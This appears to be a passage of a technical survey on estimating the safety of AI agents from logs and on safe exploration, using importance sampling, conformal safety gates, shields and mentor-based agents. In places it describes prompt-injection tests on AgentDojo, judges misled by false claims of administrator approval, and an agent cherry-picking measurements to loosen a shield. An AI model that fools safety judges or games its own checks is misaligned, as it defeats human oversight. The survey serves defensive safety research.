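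Importance sampling also requires that the old agent had some chance of doing whatever the new one does. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that it otherwise underestimates the new agent's performance. This error is conservative when estimating reward, but when estimating harm it makes the new agent look safer than it is. If the new agent runs a destructive script in 10% of episodes and the old one never ran it, the estimate leaves out all of that harm. A simple remedy is to estimate the probability of a safe episode and subtract it from 1, which counts everything missing from the logs as harmful. Logs from a model that always picks its most probable token are nearly useless here, because they cover only one continuation of each transcript.

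Finally, the environment's probabilities cancel only if the environment hasn't changed since the logs were recorded. The old agent also must not have acted on relevant information that the logs omit.

### Fifty small differences

Suppose that at every step, whatever the history, the squared ratio of the two action probabilities averages 1.1 under the old policy. Averaging over the last step, then the one before it, and so on gives

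$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_b}[w^2]=1.1^{T},$$

which is about 117 for 50 steps. The policies behind this number can be quite similar. It is enough that the old agent chooses between two commands with equal probability and the new one picks the first 65.8% of the time. The average weight is always 1, but the median here is only about 0.07, so a few episodes with very large weights dominate the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 logged episodes are then worth about $10{,}000/117\approx 85$ episodes of the new agent itself. For 200 steps, the second moment is about 190 million, and the logs are worthless.

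This growth is known as the curse of horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it occurs because the logarithm of the weight is a sum of many terms and so becomes approximately normal, with a variance that grows with the number of steps.

An analyst can reduce the noise somewhat. If harm occurs at step 10, the later ratios average to 1 and can be left out, which leaves a second moment of about 2.6. A doubly robust estimate goes further by adding a prediction $\hat q$ of the remaining cost:

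$$\sum_t\Big[\lambda_t\big(c_t-\hat q(h_t,a_t)\big)+\lambda_{t-1}\,\hat v(h_t)\Big].$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$, with $\lambda_{-1}=1$, and $\hat v$ is the average of $\hat q$ over the new agent's actions. With exact weights, the two prediction terms cancel on average, so even a badly biased critic doesn't bias the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger safe improvements on a simple control task with this method than with plain importance sampling, which could not be used to accept a policy that differed much from the old one.

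### Weighting states instead

In an MDP, the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, so an analyst can average the weights of all histories that lead to the same pair:

$$\mu_t(s,a)=\frac{\Pr^{\pi_e}(S_t=s,A_t=a)}{\Pr^{\pi_b}(S_t=s,A_t=a)}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi_b}\big[\lambda_t\mid S_t=s,A_t=a\big].$$

The new policy's expected cost is then the sum of $\mathbb{E}^{\pi_b}[\mu_t\,c(S_t,A_t)]$ over all steps. If the two commands in the 50-step example never change the state, $\mu_t$ is the ratio for a single step, and its second moment is 1.1 at every step.

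*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) calculates the smallest error that any well-behaved ("regular") estimator can achieve with many episodes. With the Markov property, the squared error grows at most with the square of the episode length, provided the state ratios stay bounded. Without it, the error generally grows exponentially, which is known as the curse of horizon. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) likewise concludes that the curse affects all regular estimators, not just importance sampling. Weighting states by their ratios usually helps in an MDP, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that it doesn't always reduce the variance, even when the ratios are known exactly.

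The method fails when the state omits something relevant. In the edit example, suppose the state records only that a backup has been confirmed. The coin-flipping agent and both new agents then delete equally often in that state, so every state ratio is 1. The estimate is 12.5% for both new agents, but their true rates are 25% and 0%. Using the whole transcript as the state corrects this, but Kallus and Uehara show that $\mu_t$ then equals $\lambda_t$, so the weights are enormous again.

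### When the environment is known but the agent isn't

A Markov environment doesn't guarantee that logs can be used to estimate a new policy's safety if that policy reads its history. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove this with an environment that has two commands, L and R, and only one state until the final step. The last command determines success or failure. Two policies choose L at every step until the last, when one chooses L and the other R. They would behave identically on any history that contains an R. One policy always succeeds and the other always fails, but an analyst who checks them only on logged transcripts can't tell them apart unless the logs contain an unbroken run of L up to the last step. If the logged agent chose at random, a run of 20 would appear about once in a million episodes.

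The environment in this example is fully known, so the analyst could run both policies in a simulation. Zhang and Jiang study a method that fits a POMDP to the logs, then runs the new policy in that model to generate its own histories. They prove that the number of episodes the method needs grows only polynomially with episode length, provided that the candidate models include the true one and the logs cover the relevant hidden situations.

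Their theorem also needs informative observations. If the logged agent used its history, each observation must by itself provide evidence about the current hidden state. A file server whose output looks the same whether or not an intact copy exists fails this condition. If the logged agent was memoryless, it's enough for later observations to reveal the state. Zhang and Jiang conjecture that the method fails when the logged agent has a memory and only later observations are informative, but they leave the question open. Logs from language-model agents often fit this case.

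### Changing the policy only when the evidence is strong

Thomas and colleagues use importance sampling to decide whether a new policy is good enough to run. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm searches for a candidate using a fifth of the logged episodes, then tests it once on the rest. It returns the candidate if a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns "no solution found". It tests only one candidate because each further test on the same data would be another chance to accept a bad policy by luck.

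Thomas and colleagues' strictest bound cuts off weighted returns above a threshold. Because returns are never negative, this can only lower the estimate, so a few huge weights can't get a bad policy accepted. The same test can measure safety if each safe episode gets a return of 1 and every other episode gets 0. The probability of accepting a policy that is safe less often than the required minimum is then at most $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues wrote the method for policies that use the current state or observation, but the derivation above extends the weights to agents that read their whole history.

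On the control task Mountain Car, improved policies could pass the strict bound with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search stayed closer to the old policy. No change passed with 50 episodes. Looser bounds needed less data but rely on approximations. At most 0.6% of Mountain Car policies were wrongly declared safe, against an allowed 5%, and none were on the other two tasks. An agent that runs for fifty steps would be harder to approve, because the cut-off removes the large weights that make up most of the estimate.

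Repeating the procedure adds to the risk. Over $k$ rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is at most $k\delta$, which is 50% for ten rounds at $\delta=5\%$. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave this bound as $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*.

### Safe improvement with a finite memory

In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) avoid episode weights by assuming that a finite memory is enough. Every history longer than $k$ must be equivalent to one of length at most $k$, meaning that each action has the same expected reward and the same probabilities for what follows under both. The old policy must be a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory nodes and moves between them after each action and observation. The memory node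 and the latest observation together then serve as the state of an ordinary MDP.

The algorithm estimates this MDP from the logs and looks for a better policy. Wherever the logs contain a combination of state and action at most $N$ times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old one did. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's performance is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

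$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|X|\,|A|\,2^{|Z|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat\rho_{\text{new}}-\hat\rho_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $X$, $A$ and $Z$ are the sets of states, actions and observations, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward, and $\hat\rho$ is the performance in the estimated MDP. This bound is very loose. With 20 states, three actions, two observations, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=100$, the first term is about $34\,V_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than $2\,V_{\max}$. Simão and colleagues used the same discount factor and values of $N$ up to 100, so the support for their method at these settings comes from their experiments.

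The experiments used 500 sets of logs for each setting. In a maze that nearly satisfies the memory assumption for $k=2$, the new policies reliably beat the old one, even with $N=5$. Only the average of the worst 1% of results fell below the old policy's performance.

Their voicemail task violates the assumption for every $k$. The agent must save or delete a message and can ask the user which, but it may mishear the answer. Each further answer changes the odds, as repeated backup confirmations do on the file server. When the old and new policies could use only the latest observation, the new one often did worse, even with $N=50$ and plenty of data. The old policy's randomness had partly made up for its lack of memory, but with enough data the algorithm no longer had to copy that policy and replaced it with a deterministic one. Remembering one more observation made the improvement reliable,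 but raising $N$ alone did not.

A language-model agent with a short memory may violate the assumption in the same way. If its memory is instead the full transcript, almost no state recurs $N$ times, so the algorithm returns the old policy nearly unchanged.

### Counting clean episodes

If the developer can run the new agent in a sandbox or under close supervision, a much simpler method is available. Suppose the agent causes harm with probability $p$ per episode. The probability of $n$ independent episodes without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an exact upper bound at 95% confidence:

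$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=300$ episodes, the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes. Each complete episode counts as one data point, so the agent and environment may have any memory within an episode. Computing the bound also does not require action probabilities.

Independence between episodes is easy to overstate. In one part of Ray's AgentDojo experiment, none of 560 attacks succeeded against the agent even without a gate. If the episodes were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.5%. But the 560 episodes combined 40 user tasks with 14 attack goals. If success depended only on the attack goal, there would be 14 independent observations, and the bound would be 19%.

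Repeated testing can also let an unsafe agent pass. An agent with a true risk of 1% per episode passes a 300-episode test 4.9% of the time. If a developer keeps modifying the agent after failed tests without making it any safer, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%.

### Calibrating a gate

Ray sets a gate's threshold by conformal calibration, the method described earlier for camera-based filters. To keep the risk over an episode of $H$ steps within $\delta$, the calibration aims for a risk of $\delta/H$ at each step. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest risk score among $n$ known violations, where $k$ is $(n+1)\delta/H$ rounded down. Summing over the $H$ steps bounds the total risk by $\delta$, even if the steps depend on one another.

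The proof assumes that violations in deployment are exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Harmless actions can differ between calibration and deployment, since they affect only how often the gate blocks unnecessarily. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and episodes, so the risk for a particular group of users can be higher.

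Dividing $\delta$ by $H$ means calibration needs many known violations. With $\delta=5\%$ and $H=50$, the target is 0.1% per step. If there are fewer than 999 known violations, $k$ is zero and the gate blocks everything.

Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor $H$. Each episode's score is the lowest score among its violations, or infinity if it has none, and the threshold is the $k$-th smallest episode score, with $k=(n+1)\delta$ rounded down. A 5% target needs at least 19 episodes, because with fewer, $k$ is zero and the gate blocks everything. But whole episodes must now be exchangeable with those in deployment. Logs recorded without a gate may not meet this condition, because a block can change what the agent does next.

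Ray tested single-step calibration on the 23 judges' AgentDojo ratings described earlier, using half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it. At a 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything because the calculation needs 19 attack goals, and half of the 35 is at most 18. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attack goals but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks.

A better judge can meet the same target while blocking fewer harmless calls. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also at 10%, a judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3% of harmless calls, one with 3 billion blocked 58%, and one with half a billion blocked all of them. But the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who disguise violations, for instance with false remarks about an administrator's approval, which misled most of Ray's judges.

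### After a change of model, prompt or users

A developer's prompt is part of the policy, while users' messages are part of the environment. The two kinds of change therefore affect the methods differently:

| Method | New model or developer prompt | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting episodes | Old logs still work if they cover the new behaviour | Needs new logs or a correction for the mix of users |
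| Weighting states | Same, if the state is Markov and the new ratios are known | Needs new logs or a correction for the mix of users |
| Finite-state controllers | Guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returned | Needs new logs |
| Counting clean episodes | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Conformal calibration | Needs new calibration if violations look different to the judge | Same |

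The developer can make the correction if the logs identify the type of user and each type behaves as before. Suppose attackers account for 10% of logged episodes but 50% of future ones. The developer multiplies the weights of attack episodes by $0.5/0.1=5$ and those of all others by $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$. The developer cannot correct for an attack that never appears in the logs. Finding no harm in a test with ordinary users doesn't show that the agent is safe against such an attack either, because an agent may cause harm only when attacked, as the largest model did in Baheri and Wei's sandbox.

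## Can an agent explore safely in an environment that is not Markov?

Logs contain no evidence about a command that nobody has run. An agent that learns while it operates has to try such a command to find out what it does, and the first try may cause irreversible damage.

### A way back from every state

Guarantees for exploring agents usually rely on ergodicity, which means that from any state some policy eventually reaches any other state, so no mistake is permanent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much. Instead of assuming ergodicity, they require the agent to explore only in ways that let it recover from the states it visits.

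*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a way to judge states the agent hasn't visited. The agent starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It estimates the safety of other states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from measurements at similar points, and enters only those it is confident are safe. The test case is a rover on unmapped terrain, where a slope probably resembles the slope one metre away.

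Both methods need states that the agent can revisit. If the states are full histories, the agent can never revisit one, because even *restore* after a deletion makes the transcript longer. Returning then makes sense only for a summary of the history, such as whether the directory and an intact copy exist. Similarity between histories is also hard to use, because two transcripts that differ only in "backup confirmed" and "backup failed" are nearly identical as texts, yet deletion is fine after the first and disastrous after the second.

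### The two-action trap

Suppose the file server has an undocumented command, *optimise*, and an agent that never uses it earns a reward of 0.5 per step. On server A, running the command once raises the reward to 1 forever. On server B, it wipes the disk and lowers the reward to 0 forever.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent ever runs *optimise* if all it has seen is ordinary work. Until the first use, the two servers produce the same transcripts, so $q$ is the same on both. The agent destroys server B with probability $q$ and misses the better reward on server A with probability $1-q$. These probabilities add up to 1, so even a policy that remembers its whole history cannot make both small.

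*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a harsher version with no safe default. One action keeps the reward at 1 and the other is a trap that makes it 0 forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its first action is a guess, so in at least one of the two possible environments it falls into the trap with probability at least 1/2.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort the ways around this problem into three groups: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. They also warn that some theories hide the problem by comparing the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has just wiped server B is performing optimally, since every policy now earns 0.

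### Curiosity in general environments

General reinforcement learning does not assume the Markov property. An environment $m$ gives the probability $m(o,r\mid h,a)$ of the next observation $o$ and reward $r$ after the complete history $h$ and action $a$. The agent must handle every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

One ambitious goal in this setting is strong asymptotic optimality. Let $V_m^\pi(h)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ from history $h$ onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V_m^*(h)$ be the best achievable value. The goal is

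$$V_m^*(h_t)-V_m^\pi(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1, in every computable environment } m.$$

Strong asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the optimal policy from the current history onward, so past disasters don't count against the agent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that an agent with a bounded planning horizon can meet this standard by exploring more when it expects to learn more.

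Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove what this costs. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed, computable plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability above some $\varepsilon>0$. Their theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, under which the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. The proof is by contradiction, here for a plan of one step:

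1. Suppose the agent tries the plan $n$ times and never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the plan has run $n+1$ times, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too.
3. The agent never triggers the difference, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, one more try would always have been worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.

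By induction, the same holds for longer plans, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. Its chance of surviving $n$ separate tries of a destructive plan is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, that chance is under 0.005% after 10,000 tries.

Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Incapacitation needn't be bad. For example, a classical shield with a correct abstraction makes data loss inaccessible, and an agent behind it can keep exploring indefinitely.

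I wouldn't read the theorem as a forecast for language-model agents, since none of them comes with a guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

It rules out the goal itself, at least for an agent without outside protection. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward can decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another action might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the other action at step 100 and fails, a further try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the familiar action.

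### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent with a safety guarantee in general environments. It keeps a countable list of possible environments, each with a weight $w(m\mid h)$ that it updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable environments until their total weight exceeds $\beta$, for example 0.95, and finds the policy with the best worst-case value among them. A mentor, such as a human, sometimes chooses the action instead. The agent defers to the mentor when doing so looks sufficiently better than following its own pessimistic plan. It also always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

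The main theorem concerns an event $F$ that has never happened, such as the first deletion without a confirmed backup. Let $m^*$ be the true environment, and let $m_F$ be a copy of it in which all rewards are 0 forever once $F$ happens. Until then the two make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value $c$:

$$w(m_F\mid h)=c\,w(m^*\mid h).$$

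The environments that the agent ignores have a total weight below $1-\beta$. As long as the weight of $m_F$ is more than $1-\beta$, the agent plans for it, and any action that causes $F$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action or defers.

The guarantee can fail only if misleading observations push the weight of $m_F$, and hence that of the truth, too low. Write $\xi$ for the weighted average prediction of all environments on the list. After an observation and reward $x$, Bayes' rule gives

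$$\frac{1}{w(m^*\mid h,a,x)}=\frac{1}{w(m^*\mid h)}\cdot\frac{\xi(x\mid h,a)}{m^*(x\mid h,a)}.$$

Averaged over the true probabilities of $x$, the last fraction is at most 1. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale, and the inequality behind barrier certificates limits how likely it is ever to become large. The result is

$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself causes } F \text{ for the first time})\le\frac{1-\beta}{w(m_F)},$$

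where $w(m_F)$ is the initial weight. There is no time limit. Every probability in the argument is conditional on the complete history, so the Markov property never comes up.

The designers don't have to describe $F$, or even think of it. But the guarantee requires that the true environment and $m_F$ both be on the list, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. To ensure that $m_F$ is on the list, Cohen and Hutter include every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and require that a program can recognise $F$ within similar limits. The mentor can still cause $F$.

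The event also has to be identifiable from the history and the action, because $F$ is a set of histories and actions. "Deleting without a confirmed backup" meets this requirement, but "deleting when the confirmation was false" doesn't, since the same transcript can occur whether the backup is intact or damaged. The protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor once deletes a folder of temporary files without a backup, the theorem no longer covers deletions without a backup in general, though it may still cover a narrower event, such as deleting a customer's directory without a backup.

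$\beta$ may also have to be very close to 1. For a 1% limit and an initial weight of 0.001, it has to be 0.99999. If the weight is $2^{-100}$, which is plausible when it reflects the length of a 100-bit program, $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-32}$. A period of mentor-led work beforehand can raise the weight of the truth considerably, but not the ratio $c$.

Despite this caution, the agent's value at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to 0, though Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. The agent can also do better than it would by imitating the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half of the time.

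Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent for a realistic list of environments. A developer could approximate it by taking forecasts from several learned world models and acting on the worst. However, the proof holds only if $m_F$ is on the list, and if none of the learned models treats *optimise* as a possible disaster, their agreement offers no protection.

### Asking for help

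Cohen and colleagues' own answer to the curiosity theorem is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They tested an approximation on a 10×10 grid with permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred in about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, because when it acts on its own it can still generalise badly and walk into a trap.

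Kosoy proves a guarantee with explicit rates, but for a much smaller class of environments. The environment is one of $N$ known MDPs with finitely many states, and each hypothesis specifies one of these MDPs and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under it. It acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, and otherwise delegates to the advisor.

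With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. This algorithm can run on a computer, but its worst-case bound also contains a factor of $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor alone makes the bound uninformative until the planning horizon reaches around $10^{18}$ steps. A language-model agent also doesn't come with a finite list of hypotheses.

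Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, need neither a finite list nor an MDP for safety. Each new situation $x_t$ may depend on everything that happened before. The mentor has a fixed policy $\pi^m$, and $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$. In place of the Markov property, they assume that advice carries over to similar situations:

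$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, the interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe one of two actions varies independently from section to section. With $L=1$, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 0.0025% on average, while the mentor is always safe. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has to guess in almost every section and is wrong about half of the time. Its expected risk adds up to 12.5 over those steps, so it survives with probability about $e^{-12.5}$, or four in a million. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions goes to 0 is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows.

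The remedy is to also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent learns a default policy from the mentor's answers. Before each action, it finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the distance between that situation and the current one exceeds a threshold. Learning the default policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how dangerous each one can be. Over longer and longer runs, both the total extra risk and the rate of questions go to 0.

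"Extra" here means compared with the mentor in the situations that the agent actually meets. This measure therefore doesn't penalize the agent for harmless-looking choices that lead to a situation even the mentor can't handle. The 2025 paper accounts for such choices by comparing the agent with a mentor who has acted from the start, and it also guarantees nearly the mentor's reward. Plaut and colleagues use an MDP here because they have to show that small differences in actions lead to small differences in the states reached later, which requires transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

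A program can carry out the distance check, but its results improve very slowly in high dimensions. If situations are points in $n$ dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, and so does the bound on extra risk, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this factor is 3% in one dimension, 53% in ten and 99% in a thousand. Language models' numerical representations of text often have a thousand dimensions or more, so an agent that followed this rule would ask almost all the time. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and measures distances perfectly, so that it places "confirmed" and "failed" far apart.

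### Known equations with unknown parameters

The prospects for safe exploration are better when engineers know how the environment works except for the values of a few parameters. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build shields that start strict and become more permissive as measurements come in.

One example is a train that has to stop before a fixed point. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. The brakes are set to $B$, but an unknown constant disturbance $\varphi$ weakens them, so the shield must assume a braking rate of $B-\bar\varphi$, where $\bar\varphi$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$. At 20 metres per second with $B=1$, the train needs 400 metres if the bound is 0.5. If measurements lower the bound to 0.1, it needs only 222 metres, so the shield lets it accelerate for longer.

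If each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ measurements gives the bound

$$\bar\varphi=\text{average}+\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

which is too low with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The constant $z_\varepsilon$ comes from the normal distribution. Each update uses up $\varepsilon$ of a total risk budget, such as one in a million, and when the budget is gone the bounds stay where they are. If every bound is right, the train stays safe by the same kind of induction as behind a classical shield. The probability that any bound is wrong is at most the budget, and this covers a run of any length.

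Feng and colleagues state the theorem for an MDP that fits their equations. The history is useful here because $\varphi$ stays the same, so old measurements remain informative. If rain changed the disturbance halfway through, the old measurements could make the shield too permissive.

Another condition is harder for a language-model agent to meet. Whoever decides which measurements to use, and how much of the risk budget to use on them, must not see their values. Otherwise the agent could keep only the most favourable ones, much as a developer could repeat a safety test until an unsafe agent passes. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, and the agent in the theorem sees only the resulting bounds. The proof does not cover an agent that reads raw measurements in its transcript and then chooses what to measure next. Such an agent would need a separate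 program to take the measurements on a fixed schedule and hide the values from it.

This method is the closest of these to practical use, because the finished shield only evaluates a few formulas at each step. But an expert has to write the equations and prove that the shield's rule is safe for all parameter values within the bounds. On the file server, an expert could do this for a quantity such as the fixed but unknown time a backup takes to reach a second disk. The shield could block deletion until an upper bound on that time has passed, and shorten the wait as measurements accumulate. But for *optimise*, the expert has no equations to start from.
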